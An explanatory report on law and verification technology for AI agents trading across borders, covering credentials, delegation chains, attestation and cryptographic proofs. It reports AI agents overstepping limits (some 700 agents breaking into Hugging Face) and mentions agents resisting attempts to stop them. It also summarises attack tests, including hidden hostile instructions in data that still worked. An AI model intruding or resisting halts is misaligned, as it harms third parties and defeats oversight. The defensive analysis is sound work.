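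Governments can sometimes use other laws to stop a model that many agents depend on. An export-control order barred only foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, but Anthropic couldn't separate its users by nationality and had to withdraw the models for everyone in June 2026. Such an order can stop many companies' agents at once, including those that have done nothing wrong, but it doesn't affect agents that run on other models.

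It may also be unclear, even to a regulator with full legal powers, whose agents to halt. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Perez, Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Perez adds that agents, unlike trains or factory machines, may resist attempts to stop them.

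Stock exchanges can halt together because the SEC has authority over all of them and they all use the same index to trigger a halt. For agents, there is no common regulator, no complete list of platforms and no agreed measure of trouble. A federation could set rules for its own members on who may call a halt, what evidence is required, who pays for a mistaken halt and who decides when business resumes. The halt would still not reach an agent that moved its business to a platform outside the federation.

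## When agents fall under more than one country's law

The supplier in the procurement case was in another country, and the part it shipped broke the rules of the market where the finished product would end up. A purchase across a border raises four separate questions:

1. Whose law applies to the deal?
2. Does a credential from one country have legal effect in another?
3. May the goods, and the data that travel with them, cross the border?
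4. Where can the party that loses out get evidence and redress?

Agreeing on which country's law governs a contract rarely settles which other laws apply. For example, two companies can agree that Dutch law governs their contract, but the part being sold can still be illegal in Canada.

### The law of the contract and the law of the market

Companies can usually choose the law that governs a commercial contract. If two agents close a sale without choosing one, a court in the EU would normally apply the law of the seller's country, under the Rome I Regulation. If both companies' countries have joined the UN convention on the international sale of goods, that convention governs much of the deal unless the parties opt out. An agent that negotiates only a part number, a price and a date may therefore accept foreign rules on defects and late delivery that nobody at its company has read.

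Fisher and McCormack (2026), in *Identity, Trust, and the Legal Foundations of Agentic Commerce*, complain that agents' agreements currently consist only of the exchange, with no record of the terms or the governing law. They want every agreement to name its jurisdiction. Both have a stake in this, since Fisher heads the blockchain company Integra Ledger and McCormack heads the American Arbitration Association. But a field for the governing law would add very little to a message format, and it would settle a point that companies could otherwise argue about for months.

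Some legal systems may also leave it unclear whether two programs can make a contract. UNCITRAL, the UN's trade law commission, drafted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024 to remove that doubt. Under the model law, a contract is not invalid merely because an automated system formed it without human review. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, the system's actions count as those of whoever uses it to form contracts. Suppose a manufacturer's purchasing agent orders 10,000 parts instead of 100. Under an optional provision, the supplier can't rely on the order if the manufacturer could not reasonably have expected it and the supplier knew or should have known that. The model law is a template and binds nobody until a country enacts it.

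A choice-of-law clause covers only the contract. Product rules, export controls and sanctions apply whichever law the parties choose. Which of them apply depends on where the goods are shipped from, where they arrive and sometimes who made them.

### Valid signatures without legal effect

The supplier's software can check a foreign signature in a fraction of a second, but whether a court will give the signature any weight depends on the law. The EU's rules are in eIDAS, its regulation on electronic identification and "trust services" such as issuing certificates and timestamps. A "qualified" electronic signature, which must meet the strictest requirements, has the same legal effect as a handwritten one. Services from a provider outside the EU are treated as qualified only if the EU recognises them through an implementing act or an agreement with the provider's country. A court in the EU can't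 reject other electronic signatures as evidence merely because they aren't qualified, but a company relying on one may have to persuade the court that the signature is reliable.

The European Business Wallet would add a common tool for companies. The European Commission proposed it in November 2025 as software with which a company can identify itself, sign documents and share verified licences or permits. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) contains the member states' version. It offers a foreign supplier two ways in:

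- The supplier can get a wallet from a European provider, after a check of its identity. It may hold only one set of identification data, so it can't appear as several companies.
- It can use a wallet from its own country if the Commission has declared that wallet, or the country's whole framework, equivalent. The Commission must first assess data protection, cybersecurity and independence from "high-risk governments".

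The Commission can suspend or repeal its recognition of a foreign wallet. A supplier's credential could then lose its legal standing even if the supplier's keys are safe and its conduct has not changed. Software that accepts foreign wallets would need to check the Commission's published list regularly, much as it checks for revoked credentials.

The wallet suits companies better than agents. The Council's text lets an owner delegate to "employees or other authorised natural or legal persons", and an AI agent is none of these. In February 2026 a consortium that includes Bosch, Ericsson and Visa Europe proposed extending the wallets to agents, but gave no specific design. Under the Council's text, the authorisations in a wallet are also purely technical, and neither create nor limit a power of attorney. A wallet might therefore show that a user can sign orders up to €50,000 when the company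 never gave that user the legal power to do so. Public bodies would have to accept wallets for official procedures, but a review after five years would consider whether anyone should have to use them.

None of this is law yet. The Council adopted its position on 9 June 2026 (Agence Europe, *EU Council adopts general approach on European Business Wallet, with national flexibilities*). It was still negotiating with the European Parliament in late October, according to an automated tracker (BILL·legislative alert, *Establishment of European Business Wallets*). EU leaders want an agreement before the end of 2026 (The Brussels Times, *EU pushes for digital wallets to streamline cross-border business verification*). Under the Council's version, most of the rules would not apply until a year after the last set of technical rules takes effect, so companies are unlikely to use the wallets under this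 law before 2028.

A country that enacts UNCITRAL's 2022 model law on identity management and trust services gives foreign electronic identification and trust services the same legal effect as domestic ones if they are at least equally reliable. A court can judge reliability after a dispute has begun, or an authority can designate reliable services beforehand. Agents need services to be designated beforehand because they can't wait for a court to decide whether a credential was reliable enough.

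### Company identifiers and agent mandates

Even where the law recognises a credential, the two sides must know which company it refers to. The Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) is a 20-character code that identifies one organisation and is the same in every country. Banks and regulators already use it widely. GLEIF, the foundation that runs the system, answers to a committee of public authorities from more than 50 jurisdictions. Anyone can copy an LEI, so including one in a message does not prove who sent it. The verifiable LEI (vLEI) is a signed credential that links the code to a cryptographic key and can also show that a named person holds a particular position in the company.

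GLEIF's *Agentic AI in Payments* (2026), a working paper, proposes adding "Agent Mandate Credentials" below the vLEI. In its main example, a chief financial officer authorises an agent to exchange currencies for the company:

1. The officer already holds a credential that links them to the company's LEI.
2. The officer issues the agent a mandate that specifies what it may do, up to what amount, with which counterparties and until when.
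3. The agent sends its payment instruction together with the whole chain of credentials.
4. The payment provider checks the company's identity, every link in the chain, whether anyone has revoked the mandate, and whether the payment falls within it.
5. The provider makes the payment with its own access to the payment system, so the agent never holds the account password. The agent signs a record of what it did.

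The mandate resembles the one in Google's payment protocol, AP2, but starts from an identified company instead of a consumer. It would help most in establishing on whose behalf an agent acts, the second of the five questions in the procurement case. A supplier in Vietnam could trace an agent to an officer of a German manufacturer without joining a German scheme.

GLEIF has not yet defined the credential's fields, set a standard way for payment providers to check it, or decided whether an agent may pass its mandate on. One passage of the paper describes the credential as the agent's identity and puts the limits in a second, linked credential, while another puts the limits in the credential itself. Two companies that built from different passages might be unable to read each other's mandates.

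Courts may also disagree about what a mandate means. In many jurisdictions a machine can't act as a legal agent, and a responsible person must remain accountable. A person's advance approval may satisfy that requirement. But as GLEIF acknowledges, the credential can prove only that the person gave the approval, and a court will decide whether that was enough.

GLEIF has an interest in the proposal because it would make GLEIF's system more important. The paper also lists GLEIF among the bodies that could run the software that approves or refuses each payment. Several co-authors work for companies whose products the paper presents as examples. The paper acknowledges that each candidate has commercial reasons to want the job of running the software, and GLEIF does not endorse the paper as its official position.

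### A machine check for the regulated component

Neither a wallet nor a mandate would have shown that the substitute component was unlawful. Tatipamula, Attermann and Cerf want agents to verify compliance before they accept an action instead of reconstructing it later from logs. For the component, such a check needs at least six inputs: the product class *c*, the origin *o*, the destination *d*, any licence *ℓ*, the regulator *r* that issued it, and the date *t*. For each country *j*, the software tests

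OK*ⱼ* = Free*ⱼ*(*c*, *t*) ∨ Licensed*ⱼ*(*c*, *ℓ*, *r*, *t*)

The first term is true if country *j* lets the product through without a licence on that date. The second is true if there is a signed licence that covers the product and is in force, and if the regulator that issued it has the power to do so. The order passes only if both ends allow it:

Pass = OK*ₒ* ∧ OK*_d*

"OK" means that the goods may leave the country of origin and that they may enter and be sold in the destination country. If the goods or the finished product pass through a third country, its rules add another condition.

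A computer evaluates this in microseconds once it has the inputs. The inputs are the hard part:

| Input | What someone can sign | What still needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Product class | The maker signs the part number and technical data | Which legal category the data put the part in |
| Origin | The carrier signs where it collected the goods | Which country counts as the origin if several contributed |
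| Destination | The buyer signs the delivery address | Where the finished product will be sold |
| Licence | The regulator signs the licence | Whether its conditions fit this buyer and this use |
| Regulator | A government signs a list of its regulators' keys | Whether this regulator is responsible for this product |
| Date | A timestamp service signs the time of the order | Whether the date of order, shipment or arrival counts |

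A dishonest supplier can also sign false technical data. A company could prove cryptographically that it ran the check correctly, but the proof would not show that the data was accurate.

The software therefore needs a third answer besides yes and no. It should refuse the order if any necessary condition is false, send it to a person if none is false but at least one is unknown, and accept it if all are true. Suppose the software can settle each of the six inputs in 98% of orders, independently of the others. It can then settle all six in 0.98⁶, or about 89%, of orders, and the remaining 11% go to people. At 100 orders a minute and two minutes a review, that would keep about 23 reviewers busy.

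Lawyers have less work if the company reuses their answers. Once a lawyer has decided how a market classifies a part, the software can apply that decision to every later order until the rules change. The amount of work then depends on how often the company buys a new part or enters a new market, so it still peaks during a supply disruption.

Authorities can turn some judgements into signed facts. For example, EU customs authorities issue binding rulings on which tariff category a product belongs to. A ruling is valid for three years, which makes it useful for a part the manufacturer buys every week. But the authority normally has up to 120 days to issue one, which is far too slow for a part the manufacturer found this morning. A tariff ruling also doesn't decide whether the product meets safety rules.

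Personal data needs a similar check. If the order includes data about people in the EU, such as the names and phone numbers of staff, the sender needs a legal basis for transferring it abroad. Software can look up whether the European Commission has declared the recipient country's data protection adequate. If it hasn't, the companies may be able to rely on standard contract clauses, but they must also assess whether the recipient country's law would undermine those clauses, which requires a lawyer.

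### Conflicting rules

When two countries' rules apply, agents may do only what both permit, as with the limits in a delegation chain. Often the rules differ only in strictness. If one country allows 5 milligrams of lead in a component and the other allows 2, the agents can trade components with up to 2 milligrams. But if the supplier's country requires the supplier to report who will use the component, and the buyer's country forbids sending that information abroad, no version of the sale satisfies both. The software should then refuse the sale and record both rules so that a person can see why.

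Refusing a sale is not always lawful either. The EU's blocking statute of 1996 forbids EU companies from complying with certain US sanctions, mainly on Cuba and Iran. A European company that does business in the United States can therefore be penalised there for making a sale and at home for refusing it because of those sanctions. The company can ask the Commission for permission to comply with the American rules, but its agent can't find a lawful answer by itself. An agent that automatically rejects everyone on an American sanctions list might break EU law repeatedly and quickly. The company has to identify such cases beforehand and send them to its lawyers.

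### A model that one government withdrew

An agent also depends on the law of the country its model comes from. For example, a US export-control order issued on 12 June 2026 made Anthropic withdraw two models, which returned on 1 July.

A company whose agents relied on one of these models lost access to it for 19 days, about 50 times the yearly downtime of an authority that works 99.9% of the time. A German buyer and a Vietnamese supplier could have complied with every rule of their own countries and still had one of their agents stop in the middle of a negotiation. The stopped agent's credentials would have remained valid, so a counterparty checking them would not have noticed the problem until the agent failed to answer.

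The obvious remedy is to switch to another model, but the company must then test its agent again and may need a new mandate, because GLEIF envisages mandates that are valid only for a given configuration of the agent. To be able to switch within minutes, a company would need to test a second model and prepare a mandate for it in advance. This would help little if the second model were subject to the same government's export controls. The contract should also state who bears the cost of a delay that neither side caused.

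### Ten months for evidence

When something goes wrong, the injured party needs records that the other company, or its cloud provider, may hold abroad. The following times show how far legal procedures lag behind the checks themselves:

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Check a chain of four credentials, with recent key data stored locally | About 1 millisecond |
| Run the same check after fetching all key data afresh | Several seconds |
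| Get data under a European Production Order | 10 days, or 8 hours in an emergency |
| Get evidence under a European Investigation Order | Up to 120 days |
| Get evidence through mutual legal assistance | About 10 months on average |

The first two figures are GLEIF estimates. The others come from EU legislation and the European Commission, which used the ten-month average to argue for the production order. Since 18 August 2026, that order has let authorities in one EU country demand data directly from a service provider operating in another. An agent that places one order a minute places more than 430,000 in ten months.

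The three legal procedures serve criminal investigations. A manufacturer that only wants its money back must go through the civil courts, which can request evidence from abroad under the 1970 Hague Evidence Convention if both countries have joined it. EU data protection law can also be an obstacle, because a foreign court's order to hand over personal data must generally be based on an international agreement. Even domestic cases are slow. The World Bank's *Doing Business 2020* estimated that a standard commercial dispute took about 590 days from filing to enforcement in high-income OECD countries. The bank later ended that series because of irregularities in its data, though these concerned only a few countries. If the loser's assets are in its home country, a claimant who wins must then ask a court there to enforce the judgment.

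Arbitration makes a ruling easier to enforce abroad, and agents can agree to it in the same message as the price. Under the New York Convention of 1958, courts in more than 170 countries enforce foreign arbitral awards with limited exceptions, and no treaty on court judgments has comparable reach.

Companies can also avoid much of the wait for evidence by collecting it before any dispute. GLEIF calls for a minimal record of what each party checked at the time of the deal, how they checked it and under which conditions. The Council's wallets would log the time, the counterparty and the type of data exchanged. Fisher and McCormack recommend recording agreements on a blockchain, so that neither side controls the record. That seems unnecessary for an ordinary purchase, because if both agents sign the same text and each company keeps a copy, neither company can alter it without the other noticing.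 A neutral record matters more if one company might lose its copy, or if the companies dispute the exact time of the agreement.

The payment method also affects redress. Fisher and McCormack observe that an agent paying through a regulated provider benefits from the provider's existing identity checks, whereas one paying from a pure cryptocurrency wallet may leave the other party with nobody to pursue. Their warning fits a deal between strangers, but it is too pessimistic where the companies have identified each other separately.

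### Suing the agent itself

Even good records don't help a claimant who can't work out whose agent acted. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) regard this as the first question the law must answer after an AI causes harm. They point out that AI agents have no bodies and can copy themselves, split, merge and vanish, and that what looks like one agent is often several instances built on several models.

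Delaware, where many US companies incorporate, is considering making an agent's business a legal entity. In July 2025 the state's lawmakers asked its AI Commission to draft legislation for a trial of agents in corporate governance (Delaware News, 2025). A year later, *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) presented the plan for a company run by an AI agent. Such a company could sign contracts, own property and be sued in its own name within a supervised trial, according to The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity*. Patibanda-Sanchez is the state official who would run the scheme, and Nay founded Norm Ai, the company building it. The bill will probably reach the legislature in 2027, Spotlight Delaware reports.

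Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez cite Nay's 2023 argument that the law of several US states does not clearly prevent an agent from running a company with no human in charge. If that is right, a supervised trial would at least show the authorities which companies work this way. Other lawyers see less need for a new kind of entity. GLEIF cites the legal scholar Chris Reed, who thinks contracts can normally settle what authority an agent has and who is responsible for it.

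A foreign supplier that sues a legal entity can recover from it only what the entity owns. A manufacturer could put its purchasing agent into a Delaware company with €10,000 in the bank, and a supplier with a €50,000 claim might recover only a fifth of it. Courts in different countries might also treat the entity differently. Many countries recognise a foreign company if it is valid where it was incorporated, but some look to where people actually manage it, and an agent running on servers in several countries may have no such place. A supplier's software would therefore need to check who owns the entity, how much capital it has and whether anyone with more money guarantees its debts.

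## Checking evidence at each interaction

A supplier can demand evidence before it accepts an order, instead of looking for someone to sue afterwards. In their ACM post, Tatipamula, Attermann and Cerf want every interaction between agents to include evidence of five things: which agent is acting, who gave it authority, what software it is running, whether the action complies with policy, and which principal answers for it. They don't prescribe a technology, but researchers have built or sketched ways to supply each kind of evidence.

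Suppose the manufacturer's purchasing agent delegates a small job to a second agent, which orders 40 temperature sensors from the foreign supplier for €1,800. The order arrives with an identifier, a credential, a chain of delegations and an attestation. The supplier's software checks all four, decides whether its rules allow the sale, and adds a signed entry to its log.

### Who sent the order

A decentralised identifier (DID) is a name that an agent's operator can create without applying to a central registry. It leads to a short document that lists the agent's public keys, and the supplier uses one of those keys to check the signature on the order. Some designs compute the identifier from the key itself. Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, use a hash of the public key, so an impostor without the matching private key cannot sign under that identifier. However,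 the operator cannot replace a stolen key without also abandoning the identifier. Prakash (2026), in *AIP*, recommends key-derived identifiers for short-lived helper agents and ties long-lived agents to a web domain, where the owner can publish a new key.

A valid signature ties the order to a key, and a verifiable credential, which follows a standard format, ties the key to a name. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) notes that version 2.0 of the format became a recommendation of the web standards body W3C in May 2025. *Interoperable Architecture for Digital Identity Delegation for AI Agents with Blockchain Integration* (Saavedra Martinez, 2026) divides the check into four parts: the agent must control the right key, the credential must be unaltered, an acceptable issuer must have signed it, and the issuer must not have withdrawn it.

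If all four hold, the supplier knows which company the issuer vouched for, but not whether the issuer was right or whether the agent is working properly. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) points out that an agent can present a valid identifier and credential while running a compromised model.

Practice is well behind the standards. In 2025 the security firm Knostic scanned about 2,000 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Prakash reports that none required authentication. MCP has since added an optional login standard, but it identifies only the program that connects to the server, not the chain of agents behind that program.

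### Permission that can only shrink

The sensor order needs a chain because the manufacturer never dealt with the second agent directly. In Prakash's protocol, the chain grows by one signed block at a time:

1. The manufacturer signs a block that lets its purchasing agent buy electronics for up to €50,000. The block also sets an expiry time and the maximum number of further delegations.
2. The purchasing agent appends a block that lets the second agent buy sensors for up to €2,000 within the next 30 minutes, and states the reason.
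3. The second agent attaches the whole chain to its order.

The supplier's software checks all the blocks together and rejects the chain if any block grants more than the one before it. The purchasing agent can therefore narrow its permission and pass it on, even to a thousand helpers, without contacting the manufacturer or waiting for a central server. A valid chain proves that the manufacturer's permission covers this kind of purchase, but not that the purchase is sensible or that the second agent is still following instructions.

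Prakash tried six kinds of attack 100 times each, and the protocol rejected all 600 attempts. An ordinary signed token stopped four of the six kinds, but missed agents that delegated more often than allowed and agents that left out the reason for delegating. Software that applies a fixed rule nearly always gives the same answer, so trying each attack 100 times shows little more than trying it once. The tests confirm that the code works as designed, but a determined attacker would look for a kind of attack that wasn't tested. The required reason is also a weak safeguard, because the protocol accepts any text.

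The €2,000 limit does not track total spending, so the second agent could exceed it by ordering from several suppliers. Prakash leaves tracking the total to the manufacturer's own software. A thief who copies a chain might also be able to reuse it until it expires. Prakash prefers lifetimes of under an hour to revocation, which relies on notices that may arrive late.

### What an attestation proves

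Swapping an agent's model or rewriting its instructions doesn't change its key or permissions, so the supplier may also want to know what software produced the order. *AgentDID* (Xu and Liu, 2026) also checks, at the moment of interaction, whether an agent's context and capabilities are still valid. Attestation goes further by tying evidence about the software to hardware.

It relies on a trusted execution environment, an area of a computer that the hardware isolates from everything else on the machine, including its owner's other software. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, describe the procedure:

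1. When a program *f* loads, the hardware computes a hash of it, the measurement *m*.
2. The program receives an input *x*, produces a response *r* and computes *d* = Hash(*x*, *r*).
3. The hardware platform signs *m* and *d* with a protected key, which a chain of certificates links to a company such as Amazon or Intel.
4. The recipient checks the signature, compares *m* with the hash of the program it expects, and recomputes *d* from the message.

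If everything matches, the expected program produced this response to this input, provided nobody has compromised the hardware. Jin and colleagues built such a system for OpenClaw agents. They measured a public "guardrail", a filter that screens an agent's inputs and outputs, while the agent itself stayed private. They simulated ten changes to the filter's code, 100 altered attestations and 100 altered responses, and every forgery failed. The software ran about a third slower in the protected environment, and the machine cost 18.5 times as much per hour as an ordinary small one, though still only $0.19.

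The agent called its language model over the internet, so the hardware attestation covered the code that made the call but not the model's computation. In the researchers' test, the content filter recognised only 54% of unsafe material, and a dishonest developer could study its public code to get around it. Jin and colleagues warn against advertising their system as proof of safety.

Nguyen and Husain measured how much each kind of check adds by simulating eight organisations and trying 14 kinds of attack on agents that ran mostly small models from 2024. With no checks, 43% of attacks failed, often because the model refused to comply. With checks on identity, credentials, software and policy, 84% failed, and ordinary tasks succeeded about as often as before. Comparing the running model with the approved one stopped every attempt to swap the model, which nothing else had done.

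But about half of the attacks that hid hostile instructions in data still worked, with or without the checks. An agent can run exactly the approved software and still follow hostile instructions in the data it reads. The experiment also only simulated attestation. All eight organisations ran in a single program, and the check was a simple comparison inside it, with no secure hardware.

*Attestation is All You Need* (2026) proposes attesting whether the observed actions of an agent on a supercomputer fit the job it was authorised to do. This seems more promising against hijacked agents, but it requires somebody to observe the actions, which a supplier cannot do because it sees only the order.

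Chains of agents are even harder to verify. The supplier can check the second agent's attestation, but may not be able to check the attestation of the purchasing agent that gave it the job. If A has checked B and B has checked C, when a user may rely on C is still an open problem, according to *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026). Standards are also incomplete. The internet's main standards body published a general architecture for attestation in 2023 and a token format in 2025, but the formats for passing on the results of a check were still drafts in May 2026, according to the references in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026).

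### Secure hardware in the wrong hands

Hardware makers do not promise protection against every attacker. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that NVIDIA's description of confidential computing on its H100 chip puts "Sophisticated Physical attacks" out of scope. Since 2025, academic researchers have shown that physical attacks need not be very sophisticated. With access to a server and fairly cheap equipment, they could intercept traffic between the processor and its memory, and in some cases recover the keys that sign attestations.

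Whoever runs a server has the easiest physical access to it. If the manufacturer keeps the agent in its own data centre, an attestation reassures the supplier about intruders on the network but much less about the manufacturer. If the manufacturer rents a protected machine from a cloud company, the supplier relies on that company's staff and physical security instead. This is often better for the supplier, since a large cloud company has little to gain from helping a customer cheat over 40 sensors.

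A stolen attestation key can do more damage than a stolen agent key, because the thief can vouch for any software for any agent until the hardware maker withdraws the key and the supplier learns of the withdrawal.

### Proving the model's computation

Cryptographic proofs of a model's computation do without trusted hardware. In outline, a provider does the following:

1. It publishes a commitment to the model's weights *W*, the numbers that define the model. The commitment works like a fingerprint, so the provider cannot change the weights later without detection.
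2. It runs the model on a prompt *x* with a random seed *r*, obtains the output *y* = *F*(*W*, *x*, *r*), and keeps or recomputes the intermediate results.
3. It expresses the whole calculation as equations that hold only if every step is correct.
4. It combines the equations using random numbers that it could not choose in advance, so an error anywhere almost certainly spoils the result.

Anyone can then check the result with far less work than running the model. A zero-knowledge proof also reveals nothing beyond the truth of the claim, so the provider can keep its weights secret.

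The time needed to prove a model run is falling quickly. zkLLM, a system from 2024, needs 388 seconds to prove one run of a 7-billion-parameter model, according to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). In November 2026, *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proved 4,096 tokens, or pieces of words, from a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor. Measured per parameter and token, Sable is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM. A proof still takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, and checking it takes another 19 seconds. The whole proof costs about 6.4 cents.

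Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and roughly 19,000 of them would reveal the weights, so the system suits models whose weights are already public. Anthropic's FlashProve hides the weights and handles a model with 400 billion parameters. However, Solberg notes that by default each proof checks only the one token that follows a 1,024-token passage. In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) reports that generating a FlashProve proof takes 71 to 93 times as long as processing the same text on an ordinary server.

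Both systems produce proofs for a version of the model that calculates only with whole numbers, because the results of the usual floating-point arithmetic can change depending on how a server groups its work. Sable's whole-number version of the 32-billion-parameter model picked the same next token as the original in only 86% of cases. Song objects that commercial providers don't serve such versions, so the proof covers a model customers never use.

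Song's alternative leaves the commercial model alone and proves a random sample of its calculations. If a share σ of them is bad and the proof covers *k*, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − σ)ᵏ

If half of the calculations were bad, ten samples would miss the cheating only about one time in a thousand. Song's stricter setting uses 315 samples, because a dishonest provider could secretly retry until the random selection missed the bad calculations. At the default settings, a provider could still skip just under half of the work on every response and pass. The method is also still slow. One proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds, even under a less demanding setting.

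A proof can also cover more than the model. *zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) presents a proof that covers an agent's entire run and shows that the results of its tools are genuine. For one coding task, producing the proof took 99.74 seconds and checking it took 0.28 seconds.

A proof like Sable's would delay the sensor order by almost two minutes and cost a few cents. That would be acceptable for many purchases but unworkable in an auction that clears in milliseconds. The proof would be of little use to the supplier, because it would show only that a certain model wrote the order in response to a certain prompt, and it would be equally valid if hostile text had tricked the model. It would be more useful to the manufacturer, which pays a provider for a particular model and cannot otherwise tell which one ran.

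### Permission built for one approved action

One way to produce evidence of compliance with policy before an action takes place is to give an agent no standing permissions at all. He and Yu (2026), in *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure*, create each permission from an approved proposal. If the manufacturer used their system, the second agent would start by proposing to buy 40 sensors for €1,800:

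1. Software records the proposal, the relevant facts, the policies that apply, the level of risk and the widest permission that approval could give, *B*.
2. Several independent checkers examine this record. A low-risk action needs three approvals from at least two kinds of checker, and a high-risk action needs four from at least three kinds. For protected resources, some checkers also have a veto.
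3. If enough of them approve, a broker issues a temporary credential *E* whose scope lies within *B*.
4. The broker compares the agent's actual order with *E* and logs every step.

He and Yu call the record a "Justification Proof", but it is a structured file, not a mathematical proof. They acknowledge that if the facts in it are out of date, the file preserves the wrong reason for acting.

The researchers tested the system on 10,000 synthetic requests to change cloud infrastructure, such as shutting down a server. It stopped or escalated all 2,400 unsafe requests, while a single policy check let 336 through. Ordinary standing credentials gave access to 450 resources on average, compared with one for the new credentials. The results are encouraging, but the researchers chose both the unsafe requests and the rules for catching them, and they assumed that nobody had compromised the checkers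 or the broker. They left workflows spanning several organisations to future work. A supplier that received such a credential would also have to decide whether to trust the manufacturer's checkers.

The larger limit is that software can prove compliance only with rules that someone has written as code. A rule such as "no order above €2,000" is easy to encode, but "use reputable suppliers" is hard to encode until someone decides what makes a supplier reputable. Whether a regulated component is lawful may depend on how a lawyer interprets the law. Even a simple rule can fail. One of Nguyen and Husain's rules was meant to block repeat transactions, which it identified by transaction number. Some models left the number out, and a quarter of the attempts to repeat a transaction succeeded.

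### Repeating an authority's calculation

Suppose a trade association refuses to admit the supplier under a rule written as code. If the association publishes the rule *f* and the inputs *x*, anyone can compute *f*(*x*) and check whether it followed its own rule, though the association still makes the decision. *Trust Without Trusting* (Kroehl, 2026) calls such decisions "recomputable".

Kroehl's protocol applies the idea to a question about a whole network, which is whether enough independent organisations take part for its shared evidence to carry weight. The answer is yes only if five conditions hold at once:

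- At least 31 days have passed since the thresholds were fixed, without a valid veto.
- At least 101 organisations take part, after a filter has removed suspected fakes.
- They form at least four independent groups.
- No organisation has more than 10% of the voting weight.
- No group has more than 33% of it.

The software works out the groups from who endorses whom and ignores how organisations describe themselves. A hundred fake companies with the same endorsers would therefore count as one group. Anyone with access to the data can repeat the calculation, so nobody has to trust whoever did it first.

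Repeating the calculation can reveal errors in it, but not whether its inputs are true. Those inputs include trust scores from a registry that Kroehl's own company, MolTrust, runs. In the initial phase, only organisations under a data-processing contract can see the data, and the zero-knowledge version that would let anyone run the check does not exist yet. The five conditions describe the membership as a whole, so a supplier that disputes its own rejection would still need the association to publish the inputs to that decision.

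Kroehl has demonstrated the calculation on a test network, where the threshold is 11 organisations instead of 101. The registry holds only dozens of agents, and nobody has tested how well its defences withstand a serious attack.

### Records that both sides can check

The supplier's last step is to record the sale. In Nguyen and Husain's system, a log entry *e*ᵢ contains the agent's identifier, the model that acted, the time, the tool it used and a hash of the details. Each entry also includes the hash of the previous one:

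*h*ᵢ = Hash(*e*ᵢ, *h*ᵢ₋₁)

Each log entry stores a hash of the previous one, so if someone later changes entry 5, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 6. The organisation signs every entry, which makes entries hard to deny later. Because the log records the details only as a hash, an auditor can confirm them without the log exposing them to everyone. The log also helps with conduct that no rule can safely block. For example, a single request that reads private data from two departments may be an attempt to build a secret profile or a normal task, so the system allows it and flags it for review.

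The company that keeps the log also holds the signing key, so it could delete the latest entries, or rewrite the whole log and sign it again. The two companies can guard against this by having their agents exchange the newest hash after every deal. The manufacturer would then hold a hash covering the supplier's log up to that moment, and if the supplier later changed those entries, the hash would no longer match. Exchanging hashes does not show that the log is complete, because a hash cannot reveal an action that nobody recorded.

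*From Cloud-Native to Trust-Native* (Li, 2025) proposes entries that also refer to the agent's declared policy and to the agents before and after it in a workflow, so that investigators could follow an order from company to company. The paper presents a design but no measurements. Prakash's protocol lets an agent close the delegation chain with a signed report of its result, which the party that delegated the job or an outside auditor can countersign. Without a countersignature, the report proves who said the job was done but not that 40 sensors arrived.

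### Less than a fifth of a second

Taken together, the published times for the sensor order look like this:

| Step | Time | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| Check the signature and credential | 0.15 ms | Nguyen and Husain |
| Check a chain with one delegation | 0.3 ms | Prakash |
| Produce the attestation | 97.8 ms | Jin and colleagues |
| Check the attestation | 5.1 ms | Jin and colleagues |
| Approve the action with several checkers | 58.3 ms | He and Yu |
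| Apply simple rules and write the log entry | 0.02 ms | Nguyen and Husain |

Together, the checks take about 0.16 seconds. The figures behind this total come from different machines and mostly leave out network delays, such as the time to fetch an identifier's keys for the first time. Even so, the checks would add little to the wait, since the two language model calls took 2.7 seconds when Prakash had one agent delegate a task to another.

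The supplier can also run its checks on its own computers, so if it gets ten times as many orders, it can add servers, and no other company's orders slow down. The case for checking evidence at each interaction is therefore strong on speed.

### Where every chain ends

The claim that such evidence makes central authorities unnecessary is harder to defend. Saavedra Martinez sums up the whole check as a function:

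Verify(*C*, π, Δ, *P*, *S*) → true or false

*C* stands for the credentials, π for the proof that the agent controls its keys, Δ for the chain of delegations and *S* for their current status. *P* is the supplier's policy, which includes a list of trust anchors, the authorities it has decided to accept. With an empty list, the supplier would have no basis for accepting any stranger's credential. The other kinds of evidence also rest on something the supplier accepted earlier:

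| Evidence | Accepted beforehand |
|---|---|
| Identifier | The domain name system or a shared ledger, unless the identifier comes from the key itself |
| Credential | The issuer's key and its way of vetting companies |
| Delegation chain | The manufacturer's key at the start of the chain |
| Attestation | The hardware maker's key and somebody's list of approved programs |
| Proof of computation | Somebody's word that the commitment belongs to the advertised model |
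| Policy decision | Whoever wrote the rules and supplied the facts |
| Log entry | The key and clock of the company that keeps the log |

Prakash makes the same point about decentralised identifiers. Anyone can create one, so a counterparty needs an outside reason to trust it, and that reason usually depends on an authority. Nguyen and Husain's eight organisations have no common authority above them, but this works only because they exchange keys beforehand, so a supplier that the purchasing agent had just found would fail the check.

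Tatipamula, Attermann and Cerf reasonably reply that they accept the need for shared rules and common ways to verify evidence, and object only to central arbiters. Many anchors can exist side by side, and a supplier can choose which to accept. The hardware can also come from different companies. *AI Identity* (2026) describes CrossGuard, a system that lets protected environments on Intel and AMD processors verify each other.

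Defenders can add that an anchor's power can be limited and its conduct inspected. Nguyen and Husain's software lets each authority vouch only for its own organisation's agents so, unlike the intruder at DigiNotar, a thief who stole one authority's key could not impersonate everyone. If outsiders can recompute an authority's admission decisions, they can also catch it departing from its own policy.

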